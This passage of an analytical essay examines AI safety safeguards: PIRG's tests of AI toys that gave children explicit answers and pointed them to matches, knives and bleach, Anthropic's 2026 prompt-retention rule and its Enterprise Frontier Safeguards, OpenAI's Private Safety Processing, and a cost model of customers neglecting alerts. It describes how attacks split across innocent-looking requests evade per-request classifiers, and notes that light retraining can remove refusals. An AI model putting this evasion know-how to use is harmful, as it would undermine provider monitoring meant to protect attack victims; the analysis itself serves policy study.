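Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI about other companies using its models in children's products. OpenAI replied that its usage policies required those companies to "keep minors safe", that it offered them some tools for detecting harmful content, and that it monitored its services for violations. Murray and colleagues couldn't establish whether toymakers had to use the tools, or whether they did. The duty to keep minors safe is the kind of vague duty that Edelman studied, because the toymaker has to decide what it involves.

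In March 2026, PIRG tested how carefully providers checked new customers. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the customer planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

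Anthropic's was one of the three, according to NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, a rewritten version of an NBC News story. Anthropic has extra guidelines for organisations whose products reach minors, but developers who signed up as individuals never saw them. If that is accurate, Anthropic had a rule for this situation, but a small toymaker could easily miss it without lying.

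The sign-up test doesn't show what the providers would have done once a real toy was on sale, because they may check a customer's traffic later. OpenAI, for example, said it runs classifiers to help stop its services from harming minors. But PIRG found five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini, even though Google bars customers from using its models in products for children. Sellers of more than 20 other toys claimed to use OpenAI's models. Some of these claims may be false, since a few sellers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products.

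### FoloToy's suspension and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of PIRG's first report. In an email quoted by NPR, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had suspended the developer "for violating our policies" (Michigan Public, 2025). By OpenAI's account, FoloToy had broken a rule, so this was a breach rather than hollowing out. In its statement in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI also said that it monitors and enforces these rules. It isn't publicly known whether that monitoring had flagged Kumma before PIRG did.

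The NPR story lists advice on lighting matches among the findings that preceded the suspension. According to PIRG's report, Kumma gave its especially detailed instructions for lighting matches while running a model from Mistral, a French company. Users could change the bear's model on a web page, and OpenAI couldn't monitor conversations that went to a competitor.

FoloToy also stopped selling its AI toys for a time. PIRG told The National (2025) that the company changed its Kumma bear after an internal safety audit. AFP, citing a statement on FoloToy's website, reported that Kumma then returned with a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Because FoloToy had switched providers, OpenAI's suspension alone couldn't keep the toy off the market.

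By March 2026, FoloToy was advertising OpenAI's GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models. No public evidence shows which explanation is correct. The sign-up test makes a second account plausible but doesn't show that FoloToy had one.

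PIRG tested Kumma again for its November 2026 report. This time, the bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The improvement could have come from the bad publicity, the lost sales, the suspension, the audit or a better model.

### The toys that didn't improve

Another toymaker, Alilo, shows that exposure isn't always enough. In December 2025, PIRG found that Alilo's plastic bunny, marketed for children as young as three, gave sexually explicit answers. OpenAI was looking into the company that month, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. Alilo told NBC News that it was conducting a "rigorous and detailed review". A year later, the bunny gave explicit answers again and told the researchers where to find bleach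 and knives. PIRG concluded that whatever Alilo had fixed wasn't enough.

The review may have been a formality, or Alilo may have worked hard on a filter that still failed. PIRG tested what the toy said, not what the company did, so its results can't show which. But after the first test, Alilo could no longer say it didn't know. If Alilo broke none of its provider's rules, the bunny probably meets the definition of hollowing out, though it isn't clear which provider's rules applied.

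A robotic pet from another company, Ropet, more closely fits the first kind of failure. Ropet says the pet's Minor Mode stops it from taking new photos, but Daily Voice reports that it photographed a researcher while the mode was on. Many Amazon listings also promoted AI toys for children as young as three while giving the age range as 16 to 18 in another field.

For most toys, the safeguards run but don't block enough bad answers. Common Sense Media (2026), a group that reviews media for families, found that every AI toy it tested had safeguards, yet 27% of the toys' answers were unsuitable for children. Testers look for failures, so real children may hear such answers less often. PIRG's researchers also raised subjects that a small child probably wouldn't, although a four-year-old could easily ask where to find matches.

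In Burnat and Davidson's model, a consumer group that publishes test results increases the independent audit term, Δ. The model multiplies Δ by the penalty, so publishing the results has no effect if no penalty follows. The two toymakers' histories fit this reasonably well. FoloToy lost its provider and some of its sales soon after the first report, while there seems to be no public record of Alilo losing either at that time. But two companies are far too few to test the model, and FoloToy may simply have had better engineers.

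Retailers have since begun to impose their own penalties. After PIRG's 2026 report, Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys it had flagged (Belsky 2026, *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations*). On December 3, Amazon also removed many other AI toys and introduced strict checks on new ones (Ulanoff 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*). *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer 2026) counted at least 28 AI toys on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

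Outsiders can't see how toymakers test their products or what safeguards they use, as PIRG's R.J. Cross complained in Fairplay's *100 experts and organizations urge transparency from AI toy companies*. But they can buy an AI toy bear for $99 and test it by asking about matches. A consumer group can't buy an assistant that a company sells only to hospitals, so anyone checking that product needs access from the customer or the provider.

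## The 2026 dispute over keeping customers' prompts

A provider can check how people misuse a customer's product by examining the product's traffic. In June 2026, Anthropic made such checks a condition of using its most capable models and required that every prompt and answer be stored for 30 days. Banks, law firms and other customers objected. By September, Anthropic had agreed to let many of them store the traffic themselves, and it exempted them from the storage requirement until that arrangement was ready.

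### The rule of June 9

Many businesses with strict duties of confidentiality had relied on zero data retention (ZDR). As late as April 2026, Amazon Bedrock gave all its customers much the same privacy. AWS ran classifiers over the traffic and used the scores to spot recurring abuse, but it stored no prompts or answers, and no employee read them. It could share anonymised scores with a model's developer.

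On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable is on general sale with extra safeguards, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic announced in *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* that the storage rule applies to both models on every platform. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements.

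Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored, or for businesses without ZDR. Customers with ZDR could keep it on older models. Those who bought directly from Anthropic could turn on storage in a single workspace, so a bank could try Fable on one project without having prompts from its other projects stored.

Anthropic also barred its staff from reading the stored traffic by default. If an automated system flagged something, a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each time they did. Anthropic deleted everything else after 30 days unless the law required it to keep the data.

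The main reason for the rule was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. According to the security blog rud.is (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report added another reason, which is that a thief who steals a customer's access key can use the model to attack that customer's own systems and staff. Anthropic reported that it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking across requests. This is the best public evidence that stored traffic reveals attacks that single-request checks miss, though it comes from the company defending the rule, and it gave no count beyond "several".

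The threat report that Anthropic (2026) published in September covers misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, and every case involved the older Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos and pointed to their stronger safeguards. The lack of cases could mean that real-time classifiers made it less necessary to store prompts, or that storing them deterred attackers. But Fable was on sale for less than three of those nine months, so its clean record is weak evidence for either explanation.

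### How Bedrock enforced the rule

Bedrock customers choose a retention mode, which determines what AWS may do with their traffic. Each model accepts only certain modes. For each request, Bedrock checks for a mode on the customer's project, then on their account in that region, and otherwise uses the model's default. If the selected mode permits less than the model requires, Bedrock returns an error and doesn't send the prompt to the model.

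A customer could therefore get access to Fable only after an administrator explicitly gave permission. At launch, the administrator had to do this through the API, because the Bedrock website had no button for it.

| Mode | What the customer permits | Fable in June 2026 | Fable in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `none` | No storage | Refused | Refused, unless AWS has approved ZDR for the account |
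| `default` | Whatever storage the model normally needs, but no sharing with its developer | Refused | Refused |
| `aws_review` | Storage, and review by AWS staff | Not accepted | Accepted |
| `provider_data_share` | Storage, and sharing with the developer | Accepted | Accepted, but AWS no longer shares anything |

In June, customers could use Fable only in the mode that let AWS share traffic with Anthropic. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that data had stayed inside AWS for every earlier Claude model on Bedrock. AWS warned in its launch post that "your data will leave AWS's data and security boundary". The security research firm Securosis quoted that line and complained that AWS had given up its neutrality and become a "passthrough" to Anthropic.

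By November, AWS had introduced a mode called `aws_review`, in which its own staff do the human review that Anthropic requires and Anthropic doesn't see the content. AWS calls the older mode "legacy" and says it does not share content with developers "today", which leaves open whether it shared any during the summer. Customers who chose the older mode in June can still use Fable without changing anything, but AWS gives conflicting accounts of who reviews their traffic. It says in one table that nobody does, and in a later paragraph that these customers are under the same review as everyone else.

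This first change addressed the complaint about data leaving AWS but kept the safeguard largely intact, because the storage and outside review continued.

Bedrock applies a lighter rule to most of the OpenAI models it sells. AWS stores only the traffic that a classifier flags, again for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full ZDR. If an attacker spreads a campaign over requests that all look harmless, the classifier may flag none of them, and AWS would have nothing to analyse later. A customer that dislikes Anthropic's condition could therefore switch to one of these OpenAI models without leaving Bedrock.

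### Why regulated firms objected

Microsoft resells Fable, but the day after the launch it told its own employees not to use the model for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk* (2026). The public learned of other objections mostly from Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

One objection was the amount of administration. A company that lets another business hold its clients' data has to tell all those clients, change its contracts and check that the business stores the data safely. Another objection was that many regulated firms work under rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents or reports on drug safety. Many customers said they valued having a person check the automated alerts, but that the person had to be one of their own staff.

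Anthropic published endorsements of the original rule from the security chiefs of Databricks, a data company, and Stripe, a payments company. Databricks later tested OpenAI's alternative, and Stripe welcomed the rule's replacement because it could keep the logs in its own AWS account. Companies choose which endorsements to publish, so these are weak evidence of what customers in general think. But Stripe's response shows that a customer can favour monitoring and still prefer to hold the data itself.

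In its August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to pose "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It still called the rule "essential" for detecting attacks that span many requests.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

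OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger but announced a different approach about a week later, on August 19. Its head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access and which security tools can detect it in another. Each conversation could be ordinary research, but together they might be preparation for an attack.

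Private Safety Processing is meant to find such patterns without letting OpenAI's staff read the prompts. The customer keeps the content on its own infrastructure. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems analyse related interactions, and if they find a risk, the customer receives a full alert while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI then decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records and may send some to OpenAI, for example to appeal.

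The Wall Street Journal saw the announcement as an attempt to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Early testers reportedly included Microsoft and Databricks.

OpenAI promised to start the rollout in September and publish a technical white paper with it. By early December 2026, there seemed to be no public sign of the paper or a wider rollout. OpenAI may have delayed the system or introduced it privately. Without the paper, outsiders can't check how much the system detects or whether the content stays as private as OpenAI promises.

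Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, told the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS that the design is entirely feasible, because security teams have long worked with signals derived from data they don't keep (*OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用*, 2026). The difficulty, he said, is verifying it. He also pointed out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Private Safety Processing therefore moves storage to customers rather than ending it, and Gogia thought the work of investigating would move to them too.

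### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

According to The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff posted the day after OpenAI's announcement that his company was working on something similar with more than 100 customers. Anthropic could hardly have consulted that many customers overnight, so OpenAI's announcement didn't prompt the design, although it may have affected the timing.

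Anthropic formally announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1, together with a new model, Fable 5.1. The companies it consulted included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Anthropic opened a public beta to eligible customers in November, and Bonifacic (2026) reported it on November 23 in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*.

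EFS has three optional parts. The customer can store the traffic in its own cloud account, encrypt it with its own keys, and have automated systems do all of the provider's reviewing. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storage and for moving the data.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how the beta works. Automated systems scan the stored conversations for patterns across requests. If they find one, they create a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team can collect from its storage or receive through an API. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team has to look those up in its own records. Nobody at Anthropic or the cloud company can read the conversations. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring, and the data never leaves its systems.

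Some headlines exaggerated the change, such as CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. The requirement still applies to any customer without an exemption. Customers with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) too must keep data for the automated systems to read, as The Stack explained. Anthropic confirms each applicant's eligibility for EFS and warns on the application page that applying doesn't guarantee access.

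### The two systems step by step

Suppose someone steals a bank employee's access key and asks the questions in Houze's example over several days. The real-time classifier checks each request and flags none of them. The prompts and answers go into storage that the bank controls. An automated monitor later analyses them together and raises an alert about the pattern. Up to this point, the two systems work in much the same way.

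With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI learns the type and severity of any alert the bank's account triggers. It can restrict the account even if nobody at the bank has opened the alert. With EFS, Anthropic says that the alert goes "directly to the customer" and that the customer's staff then handle it. Its September announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy.

| | Anthropic's June rule, bought directly | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
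|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the traffic | Anthropic | The customer, or OpenAI in a planned version | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who holds the encryption keys | Anthropic, or the customer by arrangement | The customer, where OpenAI stores the data | The customer, if it chooses |
| Who receives an alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI in outline | The customer |
| What the provider's staff learn | The flagged content | Category and severity | No content; Anthropic doesn't say what else |
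| Who acts on an alert | Anthropic | OpenAI decides on enforcement; the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer's security team |

In August, Gogia had summarized the disagreement by saying that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. EFS, at least as Anthropic described it in September, gives the customer more than either position would, because the customer holds the case and also receives the alert.

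This may work very well for the stolen key. The bank is the victim, it can cancel the key within minutes, and it knows which of its employees should be asking about remote access. An outside reviewer might mistake an authorised security test for an attack, or an attack for a test. But if a bank employee is preparing an attack on another company, the bank has less at stake and may not want anyone to find out. If a customer's management is behind the misuse, the alert warns the culprits. Anthropic reduces that danger by choosing which organisations can join.

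If an attacker uses stolen keys from ten businesses and each business stores its own data, each holds only a tenth of the evidence. Anthropic says that detection needs to connect data "across time and accounts", and OpenAI also wants to catch people who coordinate several accounts. Their automated systems could in principle compare signals from many customers without showing the content to anyone. Neither company has said whether its systems do this when each customer stores its own data. On Bedrock, AWS runs the monitoring, so Anthropic may be unable to make the comparison there.

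The length of storage also matters. Under the June rule, it was 30 days for everyone. Anthropic's September announcement refers to a "rolling window" of traffic without giving its length, and The Stack reported that customers would store the data under their own retention policies. If that means a customer may delete everything after two days, an attacker could wait until the record of one step is gone before taking the next. Deleting early would also save the customer storage fees. Anthropic may well set a minimum, since it wrote in September that detection needs data from "a meaningful period of time".

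### Whether a customer has to answer an alert

Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Pogorelec's account of the beta mentions a duty to open a Safety Case, a deadline for dealing with one or a penalty for ignoring one, though the contracts may contain such terms. One customer that Anthropic quotes praised EFS for giving it "control of what's done after something that might exceed a safeguard is detected", which suggests that customers expect to decide for themselves how to respond.

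Anthropic's usage policy still applies to these customers, so one that knowingly lets an attack continue could lose access. AWS may also suspend customers that ignore its emailed questions about suspected abuse, but its published rules don't connect those questions to Safety Cases, so a bank could answer every email and still leave its Safety Cases unread.

OpenAI doesn't describe a duty to respond either, but its system depends less on one. OpenAI receives an outline of the alert and can act on it without hearing from the customer, which gives the customer a reason to explain. The weakness is that OpenAI would have to decide from a category and a severity score. If the monitor often raises false alarms, OpenAI must either cut off innocent customers or wait for them to volunteer information.

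If Anthropic has no rule about unanswered cases, a company could switch everything on and store the traffic as required, yet make EFS ineffective by assigning nobody to read the results.

### The months without storage

EFS wasn't ready when Anthropic announced it, so from September Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR in the meantime. It later added Fable 5.2. AWS is offering this on Bedrock until December 31, 2026. After that, AWS will again store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days, and EFS is supposed to let customers keep that traffic in their own storage with their own keys.

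Anthropic announced the exemption 84 days after the rule took effect, and reports of the public beta appeared 83 days later. A customer that joined on the first day and stayed until the Bedrock deadline could use Fable for four months without having any traffic stored. In late November, customers on Microsoft Foundry were still waiting for the beta.

During this time, the safeguards for eligible customers did not include the analysis of stored traffic across requests or the human review that depends on it. According to Anthropic's page on *Covered Models*, the other layers stayed in place: real-time classifiers still checked every request, the usage policy still applied, and Anthropic's enforcement systems continued to run. Anthropic could withdraw the exemption, including in response to misuse.

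The remaining classifiers were strong, by Anthropic's account. At launch, Anthropic said its testers had found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that defeats the safeguards on any question, and that the classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Some detection of patterns may also have survived. In April, when AWS stored no prompts, it was already using classifier scores to spot recurring abuse, so hundreds of blocked attempts from one account could still have attracted attention. But a provider can't reconstruct a sequence of individually innocent-looking requests from such scores, and the June rule existed largely to catch those sequences.

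Anthropic also limited the exemption to customers' "own internal business applications". A bank could use it for its analysts, but the company that sells an assistant to hospitals would generally not qualify, because the pharmacists who use the assistant work for the hospitals. Anthropic allowed the sellers of certain products to extend ZDR to their business customers, but only on agreed terms. Most of the exempted traffic therefore came from employees whose company knew who they were, and who were presumably less likely than anonymous users to be attackers. An outsider with a stolen key would still have had the same access.

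The exemption was an approved waiver, so it didn't count as hollowing out. It still reduced the public's protection, by an amount that nobody outside Anthropic and the cloud companies can estimate.

### The case that EFS is a better safeguard

Before June 2026, a bank with ZDR had only the checks on individual requests. With EFS, it also has a monitor that can connect requests over time, so the public is better protected than it was before the dispute.

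EFS may also protect more people than the June rule would have. A bank that refused 30-day storage could keep its older Claude model under ZDR or go to another provider, and Anthropic's new monitoring would not have covered its traffic in either case. Monitoring under EFS is less strict, but it can detect more if the bank accepts it. Anthropic quotes several customers who say the change lets them use Fable for work they previously had to exclude.

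The objections about confidentiality were also reasonable. A provider that copies the prompts of many banks and law firms creates a valuable target for thieves. These firms' clients never agreed to let Anthropic's reviewers read their documents, even under a well-guarded procedure. If an automated system can find the same patterns in the customer's own storage, the central copy adds risk without adding much detection. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* lists Wells Fargo's security chief, Munish Kumar Sharma, among the supporters of this approach. His bank keeps its logs while Anthropic runs the detection.

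This argument depends on the monitor working just as well when it reads data in the customer's account, and on someone at the company responding to its alerts. The second assumption is plausible for the customers Anthropic consulted, because large banks have security teams that already handle such alerts every day. It is less certain for smaller customers that may join later.

### The case that customers bargained the safeguard down

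In mid-August, Anthropic called 30-day retention essential. About three weeks later, it exempted eligible customers from storage, although the replacement, EFS, wouldn't be ready for months. If the danger was as serious as Anthropic had said, the company could have kept the rule until EFS worked. Banks would have had to use older models for one more autumn, which would have been inconvenient but not disastrous.

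The way Anthropic presented the change also points to commercial pressure. It announced EFS alongside a new model and a response to complaints about price. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* described retention and price together as the "big win for customers". Companies normally negotiate prices with their customers, but retention also protected people who weren't Anthropic's customers, such as the targets of a cyberattack. Anthropic's long list of those it consulted doesn't include anyone speaking for them.

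The benefits went to customers with bargaining power. Large regulated firms helped design the replacement, while small businesses that wanted the same confidentiality had to fill in a form and wait. A two-person law practice has the same duty of confidentiality to its clients as a large one, though the rules are probably stricter for a bank than for most small companies.

The human review changed the most. Under the June rule, a person outside the customer's company could look at suspicious prompts, and neither the customer nor its employees could prevent it. EFS gives that role to the customer. Without seeing any content, Anthropic could have asked for something in return, such as a reply to every serious case within a few days. If it did, that isn't a visible part of the offer.

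Both accounts can be true. The interim exemption is hard to explain without commercial pressure, because it removed a layer of protection before the replacement existed. EFS looks more like a real redesign, since customers must still store data and accept monitoring that ZDR never included. Whether it is as effective as the June rule depends mostly on what happens after an alert.

### Figures that would decide between them

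Anthropic could publish how many confirmed attacks it found between June 9 and September 1 in traffic from customers that had previously used ZDR, and how many of those an automated monitor would have identified without a human reading the prompts. If Anthropic's reviewers found most of the attacks, EFS would have given up something important. If there were no such attacks, the lost months probably did little harm, though 84 days is a short time to look for rare events.

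The risk also depends on what share of Fable traffic was exempt. If the exemption covered 1% of requests, from well-supervised bank employees, the risk is minor. If it covered a third of all business traffic, Anthropic switched off much of its cross-session monitoring just after calling that monitoring essential.

The most useful information about EFS is how many Safety Cases the system creates, how many of them customers open and how quickly, how many prove to be real attacks, and what the provider does about the rest. If customers open few cases, that would show they have the safeguard but don't use it. A high rate would be encouraging only if the cases also include most of the attacks.

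A provider could measure that by running the same harmless imitation of a slow attack under the June rule, under EFS and under plain ZDR, with a few customers' consent but without warning the security teams. It would record how often each arrangement raised an alert and how often anyone reacted. The imitation should include attacks spread over several customers, because storing the data separately is most likely to weaken detection of those.

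Anthropic's motives would be clearer if it disclosed how many customers refused Fable because of the storage rule, and when work on EFS began. If the work started before June, Anthropic may have intended the rule to be temporary from the start. AWS and Google would have to supply some of the other figures, since they run the monitoring on their own clouds.

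## The argument that customers will do the minimum, premise by premise

If Anthropic sets no deadline for opening Safety Cases, a bank has to decide for itself how many people to pay to read them. A simple economic argument predicts that most customers in that position will pay for as few as they can. It has four premises:

1. The safeguard costs the customer something.
2. Most of the harm that the safeguard prevents would fall on other people.
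3. The customer can reduce its effort without breaking a rule.
4. The provider will not detect or punish the reduction.

The conclusion that customers settle at the minimum configuration depends on how much a safeguard costs them and how much harm to them it prevents. A customer may find a cheap safeguard worth running even if it prevents only a little of that harm.

### What full effort costs and what it saves

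A customer saves money by doing the minimum if

C > (p × P) + (s × H)

- C is the yearly cost of full effort, over and above the cost of the minimum.
- p is the chance in any year that a provider or regulator catches the customer and acts.
- P is what the penalty would cost the customer.
- H is the average harm per year that full effort would prevent.
- s is the share of that harm that the customer bears, including any compensation it has to pay.

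The two customers below are invented, and so are all their figures.

| | Start-up | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of full effort (C) | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| Yearly chance that someone catches it and acts (p) | 2% | 10% |
| Penalty (P) | $150,000 | $4 million |
| Expected penalty (p × P) | $3,000 | $400,000 |
| Harm that full effort prevents per year (H) | $200,000 | $1 million |
| Customer's share of the harm (s) | 5% | 70% |
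| Customer's own loss (s × H) | $10,000 | $700,000 |
| Total expected loss from doing the minimum | $13,000 | $1.1 million |
| Cheaper choice | The minimum | Full effort |

The start-up has six employees and sells a writing app. Full effort would mean paying someone part-time to read alerts and losing some subscribers because of a stricter filter. If the provider cut the start-up off, moving to another model would cost about $150,000.

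The bank uses a model for research and programming. Full effort means employing a small team to read every alert. The bank's regulator can fine it and order expensive changes. The bank also fears that a thief will steal an employee's access key and use the model to attack the bank's own systems, in which case the bank would bear most of the harm.

The start-up saves $47,000 a year by doing the minimum, so the conclusion holds. The public is worse off, because $60,000 of effort would have prevented $200,000 of harm. Full effort would be cheaper for the start-up only if the chance of a penalty rose from 2% to more than 33%, or the penalty itself rose to more than $2.5 million. A penalty that large may not deter a start-up, which can't lose more than it owns.

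The conclusion that customers will do the minimum is false for the bank. Full effort saves it $500,000 a year, and would be worthwhile even if nobody caught the bank neglecting its alerts, because its share of the harm is larger than the cost of the effort.

That result depends on whom the safeguard protects. If the alerts concerned only employees who might use the model to attack other companies, the bank might bear 10% of the harm instead of 70%. Its expected loss would fall to $500,000, and doing the minimum would be cheaper. The bank could have good reason to read alerts about stolen keys but little reason to read alerts about its own staff. If the same team handles both, though, reading the alerts about staff adds little to the cost.

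Customers can also choose something between full effort and the minimum. Suppose the start-up could halve its expected loss, saving $6,500 a year, by reading only the most severe alerts. If reading them cost $5,000, it would read them and ignore the rest. Even a customer that cares only about money may therefore do more than the minimum, although much less than would be best for the public.

### Safeguards that cost little or leave no choice

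Some safeguards barely affect honest customers. A hospital software company has good reason to resent a classifier that blocks toxicology questions, but no reason to resent a scan for child abuse images, because its customers don't send any.

Weakening a safeguard can also take effort. A busy start-up may leave Microsoft's violence filter at its default because nobody has opened the settings page. This inertia protects people when a safeguard runs without the customer's help, but it weakens a safeguard that depends on somebody reading alerts. The argument is therefore strongest for safeguards that need continuous work.

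One premise is that customers can reduce their effort without breaking a rule. This is true of adjustable filters and of alerts that no rule requires anyone to read, but not of safeguards that no customer can change, such as Google's built-in protections.

Managers don't always make this calculation, either. Some care about strangers, and others have never thought about how people could misuse the model. The formula predicts what a customer would do if it knew all five numbers and cared about nothing else, but most customers would struggle to estimate even one.

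### Who is legally responsible for a weakened safeguard

Courts and regulators can make the customer bear some of the harm by ordering it to pay compensation or a fine. If they did this reliably, it would matter less that the victims are strangers. But in early December 2026, the main AI laws rarely applied to a customer that had weakened a safeguard.

The EU AI Act is the broadest of these laws. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to high-risk systems, meaning those that belong to certain regulated products or are meant for one of eight areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The Act pays relatively little attention to malicious misuse. An assistant that answers hospital staff's questions may not count as high-risk, even if someone could use it to plan an attack.

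The Act also uses "provider" differently from the AI industry. A software company that builds an assistant on Claude and sells it under its own name is the provider of that system, Anthropic is the provider of the model, and the hospital is the deployer.

Article 25 of the Act transfers a provider's duties to another organization if that organization puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a school that adapted a general chatbot to grade exams would take on the duties of the provider of a high-risk system.

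Choosing a weak filter setting would rarely have that effect. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and a provider has almost certainly foreseen a setting that it offers. Article 25 therefore seems not to cover most hollowing out, in which the customer stays within the provider's rules.

Article 26 is more relevant because it applies to organisations that use a high-risk system. They must follow the system's instructions, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. A hospital that ignored an instruction to review alerts could violate Article 26. But the EU agreed in June 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties, so Articles 25 and 26 have little effect yet.

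Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT-6, have applied since August 2025. A customer that retrains one of these models can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at one third of the computing power that the original developer used for training. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train, a customer would have to use more than about 3.3 × 10²⁴ to become a provider. Retraining it with 10²¹ operations could be enough to remove many of the model's refusals, yet would leave the customer far below the threshold. Changing a filter or ignoring an alert involves no training, so neither counts towards the threshold.

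The EU's Code of Practice for these models addresses misuse more directly. Gardhouse and colleagues write that it requires extensive measures to prevent misuse and improve cybersecurity. But the code is voluntary, and its signatories are model providers, not their customers. It may still affect customers indirectly. A provider that has promised effective safeguards has a reason to stop customers from weakening them, especially since August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models.

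American state laws focus on developers too. California's SB 53 requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework for their most advanced models and to report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect in January 2027. A hospital software company that only uses a model has no duties under these laws. The company doesn't have to tell the developer if its product gives a dangerous answer, and the developer can report only the incidents it knows about.

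| Rule | Who has the duty | Status in early December 2026 | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 25 | A company that rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system, or makes an ordinary one high-risk | Duties start in December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products | Settings that the original provider offers |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Same dates | Systems that are not high-risk |
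| Commission's threshold for modified models | A customer that retrains a model with over a third of the original computing power | In use | Light retraining, filters and alerts |
| EU Code of Practice | Model providers that sign it | In use, but voluntary | Customers |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | In force | Customers |
| New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law | Large developers of such models | Start in January 2027 | Customers |

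Customers may still be liable under general law. Reed and colleagues note that a company isn't automatically responsible when a machine or an agent fails. Its liability depends on whether it could foresee the risk and what precautions it took. A customer that loosened a filter after reading a description of what it blocks would find it hard to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. But the victim of a cyberattack would first have to discover that the attacker had used this customer's product, which may be impossible if the customer keeps no logs.

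Banks have more to fear than unregulated customers, because they have compliance duties of their own. In Britain, financial regulation also makes individual managers accountable for what their firm does. Reed and colleagues would keep the regulated firm mainly responsible, but want regulators to recognise the risks that developers and intermediaries add.

The premise that most of the harm falls on others is therefore largely true of the start-up. It is much less true of the bank, mainly because the bank is itself exposed and must follow financial rules, not because of any law about AI.

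### Whether providers catch and punish customers

A customer that does the minimum has broken no rule, so its provider will usually penalize it only if the weak safeguard lets through a violation of the usage policy and the provider finds out. The start-up's 2% could be a 10% chance of a serious violation each year multiplied by a 20% chance that the provider notices it.

The penalty can be severe. AWS holds Bedrock customers responsible for what their end users type and what the models produce, and it can suspend a customer's access to all of Bedrock. A company that runs several products there could lose all of them because of a violation in one.

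It is much less clear how often this happens. AWS lists the grounds for suspension on its page about abuse detection but doesn't say how many customers it has suspended. OpenAI cut off the toymaker FoloToy within days, but only after a consumer group published its findings. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 concerned people who set out to misuse its models, so it provides little evidence about businesses that merely neglected a safeguard.

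A useful record would give the number of business customers each provider had warned, suspended and readmitted, and how each case came to light. If most cases began with a journalist or a consumer group, customers whose products outsiders can't test would have little to fear. The record should also include each customer's size, because a provider may hesitate to suspend one that pays it millions of dollars a year.

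A customer's size may affect how a provider treats it. FoloToy lost its access quickly, whereas large banks helped Anthropic redesign a rule they disliked. But the comparison isn't fair, because FoloToy had broken a rule, by OpenAI's account, while the banks had openly objected to one. A dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department is better evidence of what happens when a very powerful customer rejects a provider's rule.

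### The Defense Department's demand

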